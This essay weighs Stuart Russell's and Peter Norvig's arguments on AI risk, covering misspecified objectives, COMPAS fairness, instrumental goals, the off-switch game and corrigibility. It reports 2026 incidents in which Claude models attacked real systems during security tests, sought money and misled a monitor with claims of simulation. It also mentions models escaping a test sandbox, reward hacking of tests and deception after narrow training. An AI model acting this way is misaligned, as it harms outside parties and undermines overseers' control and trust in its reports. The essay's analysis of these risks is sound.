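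Russell was right to write "often". The machine dries up the river only because the farms and the river compete for the same water. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises another doubt. Russell's claim is plausible when a machine has to maximize or minimize a quantity, but less obviously true when it only has to bring that quantity to an ordinary level. For example, if the machine only had to produce a harvest worth 7, the farms would need 49 million liters, and 51 million could stay in the river.

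Modest targets are therefore safer, but as the post's title suggests, the problem can return if the machine must also minimize variation. A machine that had to deliver a harvest of exactly 7 with the greatest possible certainty would have reason to guard against every drought, every strike and every politician who might reassign the water.

The obvious repair is to add the river to the objective, but its weight also has to be about right. Suppose the machine maximizes √x + w√y, where w is the weight on the river. If w is 1, the machine divides the water equally. If w is 0.1, it leaves slightly less than 1 million liters in the river, which is hardly better than leaving the river out of the objective. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell thinks it is impossible to include every goal, exception and caveat and weight them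 all correctly, or even to know what the right ones are.

This is a strong argument for the first premise, at least for machines that maximize something in a complicated world, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can fix the mistake. In most regions, somebody would notice the dry riverbed within days and change the objective.

### Clicks and opinions

Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies train these recommender systems to maximize clicks or some other measure of engagement. A system can get more clicks by finding things that suit a user's tastes, but also by gradually shifting the user's opinions so that the user becomes more predictable and therefore easier to please. Like the water left in the river, those opinions are missing from the objective.

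In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which he prepared for a Senate subcommittee that July, Russell (2023) also argues that people with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect these systems to polarize their users even though the algorithms are neutral. He bases the claim that the systems manipulate people on theoretical analysis and simulations, including work of his own, and the claim about extreme views on "common sense". He says that secrecy at the social media companies had made it impossible to test such hypotheses in large-scale experiments.

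Later in the same testimony, though, Russell states without qualification that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". In his 2019 article he had already blamed them for "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". His evidence supports the weaker claim that maximizing clicks rewards systems for changing users, and that simulated systems seem to do this. It doesn't show how much real feeds have polarized countries, where many other things also shape politics.

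The weaker claim still helps Russell because it doesn't depend on clever machines. He told Carroll that AI systems already do harm, even when they are "really, really, really stupid", because they run on billions of computers. A small fault in an objective matters more when billions of people use the system for hours a day.

### Norvig and the utility function

Norvig also begins with machines that optimize. He told Stanford HAI that the interesting questions used to be about which algorithm optimized best. Now that good algorithms exist, he cares more about what to optimize and for whom, and he considers choosing that utility function harder than optimizing it. That choice includes asking whether a system is fair to everyone, whether it leaves anyone out and whether its data are biased.

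Norvig's example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges may consult these scores when they decide on bail, a sentence or parole. The fourth edition of his and Russell's textbook discusses one such commercial system, COMPAS. Its designers wanted a given score to mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and it does well by that standard. Among defendants who score 7 out of 10, 60 percent of white people and 61 percent of Black people reoffend. But among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 percent of Black people and 23 percent of white people as high-risk.

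Both standards seem reasonable, but even a better program generally can't meet both if one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 70 percent of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do so (its precision), and it flags 70 percent of those who reoffend (its detection rate). The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend, which is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B.

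| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, people the program flags | 350 | 140 |
| All people the program flags | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarms as a share of people who do not reoffend | 30% | 7.5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as an innocent member of group B. The program has no setting for race and makes no error in arithmetic. The difference follows from a formula:

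false alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The false alarm rate is 0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.3 for group A and 0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.075 for group B. If precision and detection are the same for both groups, different base rates produce different false alarm rates. The one useful exception is a program that never raises a false alarm, but nobody can predict human behavior that well.

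The designers could insist on equal error rates instead. Suppose they somehow built a program with a detection rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 7.5 percent in both groups. In group A, it would flag 350 people who reoffend and about 38 who don't, so a flag would be correct about 90 percent of the time. In group B, a flag would still be correct only 70 percent of the time. A judge who treated every flag alike would be too harsh on people flagged in group B, compared with those in group A.

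More computing power doesn't help with this choice. Somebody has to decide who should bear the harm from the mistakes, and innocent defendants, future victims and judges may all want different answers. Unlike Midas, who got into trouble because he forgot something, the designers of a reoffending score may have forgotten nothing and still have to disappoint someone. Norvig's problem would therefore remain even if a machine had a complete and accurate list of what every person wanted.

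Russell knows this, and *If We Succeed* includes among its open research problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. In his Senate testimony, he complained that people define "fair" and "unbiased" in various ways or not at all, and said it was not enough to point out that many definitions are possible. He wanted precise definitions, perhaps different ones for each sector. Norvig describes much the same job, although Russell would give more of it to regulators.

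The reoffending score can also fail in the way Russell describes, because its designers wanted to predict crime but gave the program an objective that rewards predicting arrests. Courts have records of arrests and convictions, which measure crime imperfectly. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, they will catch more of its residents, and a program that learns from the records will rate those residents as more dangerous than they are.

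### From an unfair score to extinction

A bad reoffending score can keep someone in jail for years, but Russell describes an objective that could end the human race. A machine is asked to return carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to its preindustrial level. The simplest solution, he told Carroll, is to get rid of the people whose economic activity produces it. If the machine is also told not to kill anyone, it could instead spend decades running a social media campaign that persuades people that having children is immoral, until humanity dies out.

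The carbon dioxide request and the reoffending score are both misspecified, and the request is arguably better intentioned. The machines differ most in what they can do. A scoring program can only produce a score, so the worst it can do is produce a wrong one. Russell's climate machine can plan over decades and persuade billions of people. If it were less capable, it would fail at its task and do little harm.

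The harm in the river example could extend to extinction if the machine were capable enough. People can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, oxygen and food supply. A machine that could push many variables to extremes would probably push some of these out of range, and it could kill everyone even if its objective had nothing to do with people. A less capable machine might pursue its objective just as hard and only dry up a river.

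Whether people can correct a system matters as much as how capable it is. A defendant can appeal, a journalist can compare error rates, and a court can stop using the software. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god lets the king wash the gift away in a river. Russell's version, where Midas starves, is the better analogy only if nobody can take back the wish. Russell believes a capable machine would prevent people from taking it back, because it could not achieve its objective if they switched it off. This is his second premise, and it needs its own defense.

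Russell does have one present-day example of a harmful objective that people have failed to correct. He asked Carroll to think of the fossil fuel industry as a profit-maximizing algorithm with human components that it replaces from time to time. He said the industry is destroying the world "and we are unable to stop it." Carroll objected that nobody would call the industry superintelligent. That is true, but it doesn't weaken Russell's point, because if people can't correct an optimizer that is no smarter than they are, they should worry more about a smarter one.

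People have failed to stop the fossil fuel industry because many of them want cheap fuel, own shares or work in the industry, and because they disagree about how quickly to give up fossil fuels, not because the industry outwits them. Asking whose interests a system serves, as Norvig does, explains this case at least as well as Russell's account of a runaway optimizer. A future AI system could likewise be hard to correct because powerful people who profit from it defend it.

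### Language models and unspoken wishes

Russell developed the first premise with a focus on machines that maximize a score somebody has written down. He told Carroll that the carbon dioxide request would be perfectly reasonable if made to another human being, who already shares our other preferences about the future. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from human writing, which contains an enormous amount about those preferences. Someone who asks a chatbot today how to lower carbon dioxide will get an answer about power plants and forests, without having to add that people should survive.

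The forum post *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* explains why this might matter in theory. The chess champion Garry Kasparov wants to win when he plays a new algorithm in public for $700,000, but he probably isn't playing his strongest chess when he plays his young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. A machine that saw only the moves could not tell what he wanted, because inferring goals from behavior requires some assumptions about what people value. The post suggests that language models could supply those assumptions, since they have learned from human text. This would help Russell too, because in his assistance games the machine learns what people want from what they do.

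Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, apply the idea to programs that act in the world by repeatedly calling a language model. Unlike a machine that blindly maximizes a number, such an agent can receive its goal in ordinary language, stores the goal in a form people can read, and behaves as though it had beliefs and desires. People can therefore predict it much as they predict each other.

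Russell replied to this kind of optimism in his 2023 testimony. He said that language models learn to imitate people, who write in pursuit of goals such as persuading a reader, winning an election, selling a product or getting someone to marry them. A model that imitates their writing may also acquire their goals, just as a model trained on text in several languages learns to use each one separately. Something in a conversation may then activate one of these goals. The goals need not be consistent, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

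Russell's example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023 it told the journalist Kevin Roose at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to its love for him. Russell thinks something in the conversation had activated a "marry me" goal. He may be right, since Sydney's persistence looks like the pursuit of a goal, but a model imitating the style of an obsessive love letter, without any goal, might have produced much the same text. Russell himself says nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to find out what goals they have.

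In the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell (2023) argued that whether it is dangerous for a machine to learn goals from people depends on the kind of goal. Some goals are common, meaning that everyone is happy whoever achieves them. Controlling climate change is one, and it would be good for a machine to learn it. Other goals are what he calls indexical, or tied to whoever has them. Someone who wants coffee in the morning wants a robot to make the coffee, not to drink it. Becoming ruler of the universe is also an indexical goal. Russell concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment," because people have many indexical goals and a machine that simply imitated them would have those goals on its own behalf.

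The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show how often language models acquire indexical goals. A model could also learn from human writing how a helpful assistant behaves, and developers train chatbots to behave that way.

An AI system could also know what people want without acting on it. Russell had made this point in 2019 in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answered that the program might well understand the problems, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective did not include them. He noted that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

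Russell's answer to Brooks works best for a machine whose objective is separate from its knowledge, like the address in a car's navigation system. In a language model, the two are harder to separate because the same training shapes both, but they can still diverge. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws. The model also became deceptive, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. This training presumably didn't erase what the model had learned about right and wrong, so its earlier good behavior must have depended on more than that knowledge. The result also offers some hope, because a good habit learned in one area might spread widely too.

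After a chatbot has learned to imitate, developers also have thousands of people rank its possible answers. The system derives a measure of quality from the rankings and uses it to improve. This measure is an objective much like those in the standard model, and it can be misspecified in the same way, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Since Russell testified, developers have also relied more on automatic scores, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. A model can get a high score by writing a good program or by finding a gap in the tests. Norvig would want to know who ranked the answers and whose idea of a good answer they were following.

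Russell has changed his first premise in replying to the objection. In *If We Succeed* he wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put in, and that there was no need to imagine machines inventing their own. A year later, he told the Senate subcommittee that language models "may be forming their own objectives", and that this was worse. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that December, Russell (2023) repeated that one should expect these models to have human-like objectives, though nobody can determine what they are. By December 2025, according to PC Gamer, he was testifying to "qualitative evidence" that current systems value their own existence above human lives.

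The revised premise covers more machines than the original, but it is harder to check. In the river example, anyone could read the objective and see that it left out the river. If a language model picks up goals in training, those goals aren't written down anywhere, so its developers have to infer them, mostly from how it behaves.

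## Whether AI acts on its own or is used by people

A bad objective causes harm only when a machine, or a person using one, acts on it. Russell's second premise is that sufficiently capable machines will pursue their objectives on their own and resist interference. Norvig usually talks about AI as a tool, and in most of his examples the harm comes from the people who use it. For years both men had to argue largely from stories and analogies, but in 2026 several AI models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organizations.

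### Coffee and the off switch

In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell tells his usual story about a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't do that if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Nobody has to build in a fear of death, because Russell calls self-preservation "a logical consequence" of the fact that a dead machine can't achieve its purpose.

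Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve them. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a runner whose terminal goal is to finish a marathon, and whose instrumental goals include buying new trainers and building up stamina. New trainers wouldn't help someone cure cancer, but some instrumental goals help with almost any terminal goal. These include staying switched on and getting resources, since a machine can usually do more with extra money or computing power.

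The robot's incentive comes from the same kind of calculation as the self-driving car's choice of road. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone switches it off on the way. Disabling the switch takes a few seconds, which cools the coffee slightly and lowers the score by 0.001.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98
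- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.001 = 0.999

The robot disables the switch for a very small gain, just as the machine in charge of the river took the last of the water.

The calculation holds only if the robot knows that it has a switch, expects that somebody may press it, and knows how to disable it. Disabling the switch must also not cause more trouble than it prevents. If people noticed the broken switch half the time and took out the battery, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone, at least until it could protect the battery as well.

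A robot's reason to prevent people from switching it off also depends on how long its job takes. If people switch the robot off on 1 day in 100, the chance that they do so during a given five-minute errand is about 1 in 29,000, too small to justify delaying the coffee to prevent it. Over a year-long project, the chance is 97 percent. Fetching coffee is a rather poor example of Russell's point, and the climate machine that plans over decades is a better one.

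In his 2019 article, Russell wrote that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligent machine than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. AlphaGo is an awkward choice, because anyone with access to its computers can switch it off. It plays Go better than any human, but it deals only with the board and can't represent or protect its power cable. For Russell's argument to work, a machine needs not only great ability but also an understanding of its own situation and the means to act on it.

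### Pinker's iPhone

Some of Russell's critics think he attributes human ambition to machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a similar objection with Russell in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*.

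Pinker thinks people confuse intelligence with dominance because the two occur together in our species. Humans evolved by competing for mates and scarce resources, so they use their intelligence partly to outdo each other. Pinker sees no reason why engineers, who design machines for other purposes, should make them seek domination. He also denies that an intelligent system has to protect itself. He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies after stinging someone because it evolved to preserve the colony rather than itself.

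Russell answered that he knew of no serious thinker who worries about machines with a will to dominate. The worry is that machines will gather resources because resources help with whatever else they are doing, a point he credits to the researcher Steve Omohundro. Pinker's examples do little to weaken this argument. The iPhone isn't a counterexample because it doesn't plan, so it has no plan that falling into a toilet could disrupt. The bee fits Russell's account quite well, since it protects itself when that helps the colony and dies when dying helps more. The bee does rule out the cruder claim that every intelligent system must preserve itself at any cost, but Russell's account doesn't require this, since his robot would also walk into a fire if that got the coffee delivered.

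Pinker made a better argument when he complained that the disaster stories require "idiocy" from everyone involved. The designers have to give a machine a single goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first, and the supposedly brilliant machine has to pursue that goal regardless of every side effect. He pointed out that even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine.

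Russell replied that adding goals helps less than one might think, because any set of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. Nobody's list of human values mentions the color of the sky, he said, but a lot of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He also had limited confidence in testing, because Intel had tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. He said engineers would have to test what a very powerful machine might do to the whole world.

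Pinker proposed building "tools that solve specific problems" instead of general, goal-driven machines. If everyone did this, Russell's second premise would be true only of machines that don't exist. But AI companies have since built general models that can work on a task for many hours without help, and have found customers for them.

In the same conversation in 2020, Russell conceded more than he usually does, saying that if he had to bet, he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected some early warnings to lead people either to work out how to make AI safe or to restrict it severely. His reasoning may not have changed much by 2026, when he sounded very different in an interview with *Der Spiegel*, but he now thought people were ignoring the warnings.

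### The break-ins of 2026

The events of summer 2026 look like warnings of this kind. In September, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude had entered other organizations' systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and it attacked real systems.

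In the worst case, a version called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to register for an email address, so it tried to get money to pay for the number, but failed. Nobody had told Claude to acquire money. It tried because money would help with the task, as Russell's argument predicts.

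Anthropic reported no comparable sign of self-preservation. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the exercise, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Its attempt to stop is almost the reverse of the coffee story.

Anthropic blamed recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It also blamed biased reasoning, because the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. To test how much this mattered, researchers restarted the model from points midway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

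The other models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise, since the company shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

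Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, no cooperation between copies of the model, and no goal beyond the exercise. These findings count against the idea that Claude was secretly pursuing its own plan, but they don't show that its explanations were reliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity also gave weak evidence that it sometimes sounded more certain than it was. When Anthropic later ran an automated monitor on the record of the incident, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

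Anthropic is judging its own product here, and it has already revised its judgment once. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out in July, the company decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The new account is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic. The company has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate.

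A configuration mistake doesn't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Claude was supposed to have internet access in that exercise. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The OpenAI case is closer to what Russell fears, because those models got past a barrier, whereas Claude used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake.

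The incidents also bear on Russell's argument with Pinker. Claude attacked real companies because someone set up a test badly, not because anyone decided that it should. Anthropic had tested its models before release, but never with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Pinker could fairly say that engineers found a fault and made progress on it, though Russell could reply that they found it after the model had attacked real companies.

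The incidents are good evidence for only half of Russell's second premise. Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, chose its own means and did damage that nobody had asked for. But the incidents can't show whether it would have resisted interference, because nobody tried to stop it during those hours. Anthropic didn't find one incident, which happened in January, until August. The testers had also told Claude to attack something and had left out the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

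These incidents make one part of Russell's story easier to believe. His climate machine keeps working on its task whatever happens to people, without ambition or hatred of them, and Mythos 5 behaved this way on a small scale. A future model that was equally reckless and far more capable could do far more damage without any desire for power. None of the incidents came close to killing anyone, though, and they don't show how likely extinction is.

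### Aircraft carriers and drones

Norvig describes serious dangers that come from people using AI rather than from machines with plans of their own. In the Digital Disruption interview, he said that technology in general is making "the ability to impose your will on the world" cheaper. Fifty years ago this took an aircraft carrier group, but now a much cheaper set of drones can be as effective. Smaller groups can therefore carry out more attacks, and AI makes them more powerful still. He sees misinformation in much the same way. Cheap human labor could already produce it, and the hard part is building the networks that spread it, so he calls AI "just another tool that the bad guys can use".

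Cheaper weapons are dangerous partly because more people can have them. Suppose each group able to do enormous damage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 0.1 percent if there are 10 such groups and 63 percent if there are 10,000, although the average group is no more malicious. Deterrence may also get weaker, because a small group may not have cities to lose, as a government with aircraft carriers does.

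Plenty of evidence shows that people misuse AI as Norvig describes. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for purposes including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One company caught these cases among its own users, so they don't show how common such misuse is or how often it succeeds.

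Most of these activities have little to do with extinction. Fraudsters need victims and people who run influence campaigns usually want an audience, so they have little reason to want everyone dead. Biological misuse is different because a pathogen can spread much further than the person who releases it intended. Misuse could cause extinction only if someone wanted to kill everyone and had the means, or intended less harm and lost control of the weapon.

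The attack that Smith reported also shows that Norvig's picture and Russell's can both be true of the same event, since people supplied the purpose and AI carried out most of the attack. Russell's argument requires a machine that chooses how to achieve a purpose, not one that invents the purpose, and attackers who hand over more of the work also hand over more of those choices. A criminal who only wanted money could give the job to a model as reckless as Mythos 5, and the model might then do much more harm than the criminal intended.

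### Open models and software full of holes

Norvig was once hesitant about open models, which anyone can download and run privately, because the company that made them has no record of what people ask them to do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least see those requests. While LeCun pushed hard for open models, Norvig thought it might be good if a request to do something terrible "gets logged somewhere".

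Norvig has since changed his mind about open models, and so has Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt used to insist that the threat from bad actors ruled them out. According to Norvig, Schmidt now says it is too late because bad actors who want such models can create them, so everyone else might as well have the benefits. Norvig agrees and thinks "there's nothing you can do about that now".

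This is true of the models already released, because nobody can recall every copy. It is less convincing for future models. A large government may be able to train a powerful model, but the small groups in Norvig's drone example mostly can't, so what they can do depends on what others release. Norvig's own worry about small groups is therefore a reason to keep hesitating before releasing each more capable model.

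Norvig puts his hope in better defenses. He says the software industry chose to move fast and accept the losses from theft and extortion, and that attackers succeed because its software is "just full of holes". Many programs are now too complex for a person to understand, but an AI system might be able to read a million lines of code, find the holes and explain how to fix them. He says he is no expert in cybersecurity, but the experts he talks to think AI may be a better tool for defenders than for attackers.

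That depends on how many holes the defenders close. Suppose a program has 100 holes, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one.

| Holes the defenders close | Holes left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 70 | 97% |
| 90 | 10 | 40% |
| 99 | 1 | 5% |

Closing 99 holes helps enormously, but if AI finds 99 and the people who maintain the program have time to repair only 30, the defenders are not much safer. They may even be worse off if attackers learn about the other 69. Attackers will also have better AI, which raises their 5 percent. Norvig's hope is most plausible for a large company that can repair all its software quickly, and least plausible for old equipment that nobody maintains.

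Safer software would help with both Norvig's concern, people misusing AI, and Russell's, since it would also keep out an AI model acting on its own. It would do little about a pathogen made with AI, the kind of misuse most likely to kill enormous numbers of people. A company can sometimes fix a program overnight and send the update to all its customers, but a vaccine takes months at best, and then people have to make billions of doses and persuade others to take them.

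### The driver who fades away

Norvig thinks AI can be complex and do most of the work while still being a tool. In an interview about human-centered AI on the podcast *Young and Profiting*, he complained about the usual diagram of self-driving cars, in which the person fades away as the level of automation rises. He would rather treat automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that designers could aim for a lot of both. Elevators have both, since they no longer need an operator but still let passengers choose the floor and hold the door.

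Norvig had also used self-driving cars as an example in a 2023 talk to business executives. According to Northeastern University's *Peter Norvig Redefines AI Success with Call For Human-Centered Solutions* (2023), he said designers may think only of the passenger but should also consider pedestrians, other drivers, traffic, unemployment and urban sprawl.

On Norvig's two dimensions, the Claude runs had high automation and almost no human control. Claude worked for up to 34 hours without a person taking a turn, and the instructions didn't identify which systems belonged to the exercise. Norvig's scheme makes this look like bad design, since the testers could have required the model to ask before it touched anything unfamiliar. Someone who thought automation meant giving up control might accept it as normal.

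Norvig may not have expected the problem to come up so soon. In November 2025, he told Digital Disruption about an airline travel company whose real value lay in knowing thousands of odd fees and regulations that its staff had discovered and nobody had written down. He said an agent might one day discover such things by acting in the world, but that this was "still a generation away" and nothing close to it existed yet. By the following summer, Mythos 5 had done a crude version of what he described, getting around several unfamiliar obstacles by trying one thing after another.

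Russell would probably agree with Norvig about the elevator and the badly designed test, but he has more reason to doubt that automation and control will stay separate as machines become more capable. Unlike an elevator, which gains nothing by ignoring its buttons, a machine with a fixed objective and a long task may gain a lot by ignoring people. A rule that it must ask first would then not be enough, because the machine would have a reason to get around it.

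## Whether advanced AI can be kept under human control

Russell wants to build machines that benefit from consulting people, because a machine that is merely given a rule would get around it. Norvig would test the product, license the people who make it, and let outsiders check the result, much as engineers did to make bridges and toasters safe. Both approaches bear on Russell's third premise, that people will be unable to correct very capable machines or prevent the harm they do. Russell thinks this premise is true of machines that follow the standard model, and he has spent years trying to design machines for which it would be false.

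### A machine that gains by asking

Russell's design starts from the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and share one objective, which is the person's. She knows what she wants. The machine doesn't, so it starts with a range of possibilities and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as it watches what she does. At each step, both receive the same reward:

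R(situation, person's action, machine's action; θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences, which only she can observe. Each player tries to maximize the expected total reward. A standard-model machine gets its objective from its designers at the start, so it has nothing more to learn about what anybody wants. In an assistance game, everything the person does is evidence about θ, including reaching for the off switch.

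Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what this means for a robot that could disable its own switch. Russell was one of the four authors. Their robot can act at once without consulting anyone, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be the value of the action to her, and let switching off count as 0. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The robot doesn't know U, so it compares expected values, which the letter E marks:

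- Act at once: E[U]
- Switch itself off: 0
- Ask: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least E[U] and at least 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

A robot never does worse by asking a rational person before acting, and it does better if it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her.

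Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to sell its owner's old piano. The sale could be worth anything to her from −40, if she secretly loves the piano, to 60, if she has wanted it gone for years, and the robot treats every value in that range as equally likely.

- Sell the piano: the average of −40 and 60, which is 10
- Switch off: 0
- Ask: a 60 percent chance that she agrees, times an average value of 30 when she does, which is 18

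The extra 8 comes from avoiding the sales she would have regretted. The robot keeps its switch because, when a person presses it, the robot learns that it was about to make a mistake. Nobody has programmed it to obey, and it need not be indifferent to its own survival.

The argument depends on her choice having something to do with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with lightning, which might also shut the robot down but would tell it nothing about pianos. People fall somewhere in between. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the piano is worth to her, asking yields 18 when she is right and −8 when she is wrong:

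(1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e

This drops to 10, the value of simply selling the piano, when e is about 0.31. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her.

Assuming a fixed error rate is somewhat unfair to people, who tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. But some people shouldn't have the switch. The original example is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off button.

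Asking also takes up the owner's time. In the piano example, the robot should ask only if the interruption is worth less than 8 to her in lost value, and she would soon stop using a robot that asked about every small item. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to assistants built on language models, which have to decide whether to ask the user what a request means or act on it without asking.

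### When asking stops paying

One objection is that the robot may stop being uncertain. Assistance games reward a robot for learning what people want, and the more it has learned, the less it gains by asking. In the rows below, the robot's expected value for the sale stays at 10, but the range of values it considers possible narrows from one row to the next.

| Possible value of the sale | Sell at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
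|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot is sure the sale is a good idea. Asking a perfect owner would do no harm, but if she might be wrong even once in a thousand times, the robot does better to sell without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that is certain what a person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational.

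If the robot is right to be certain, this may not matter much, since it will do what she wants anyway. The danger is a robot that is certain and wrong. Designers could make it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but then it gets less done, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately, which is sensible but hard to do.

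Another possible reply is that their model gives a sale the same value whether or not the owner agreed to it, but most people would mind if a robot sold their piano without asking, even if they were glad to see it go. If the owner puts a value of 5 on having the final say, selling at once is worth only 5 on average in every row, and the robot in the last row should ask an owner who errs less than half the time. This helps only if the robot knows that she cares about having the final say, so the designers have to get that right too.

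Ryan Carey thought programmers would probably get something wrong. His paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which uses an early name for assistance games, describes a machine with a 10 percent chance of containing a simple programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. Half the time, the error does no damage. In the other half, or 5 percent of all cases, the reversed sign makes the machine rate an action highly and take it when the action is actually worth −50 to the person. These cases lower the expected result by 2.5. Since nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, the person loses on average however well she plays.

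Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. In Carey's example, the faulty machine receives the order to shut down but keeps running because its estimate of the person's values is wrong. Carey then adds a switch that works regardless of the machine's beliefs. With this switch, the person can follow a cautious strategy that yields 1 when the machine is sound and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the override works only if the machine has no way to avoid it, and Carey found no satisfactory way to remove every incentive to do so.

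This is a strong objection because people want an off switch mainly for the times when something has gone wrong with the design. Russell's approach protects people when a machine allows for the possibility that it is mistaken, but less well when the part meant to allow for this is itself faulty. Carey would rather rely on one small component that engineers have checked thoroughly than on a flawless account of everything people might value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proves that no single reward can guarantee all the usual requirements for a correctable machine across a broad class of problems, and proposes separate safety goals that always take priority over the task.

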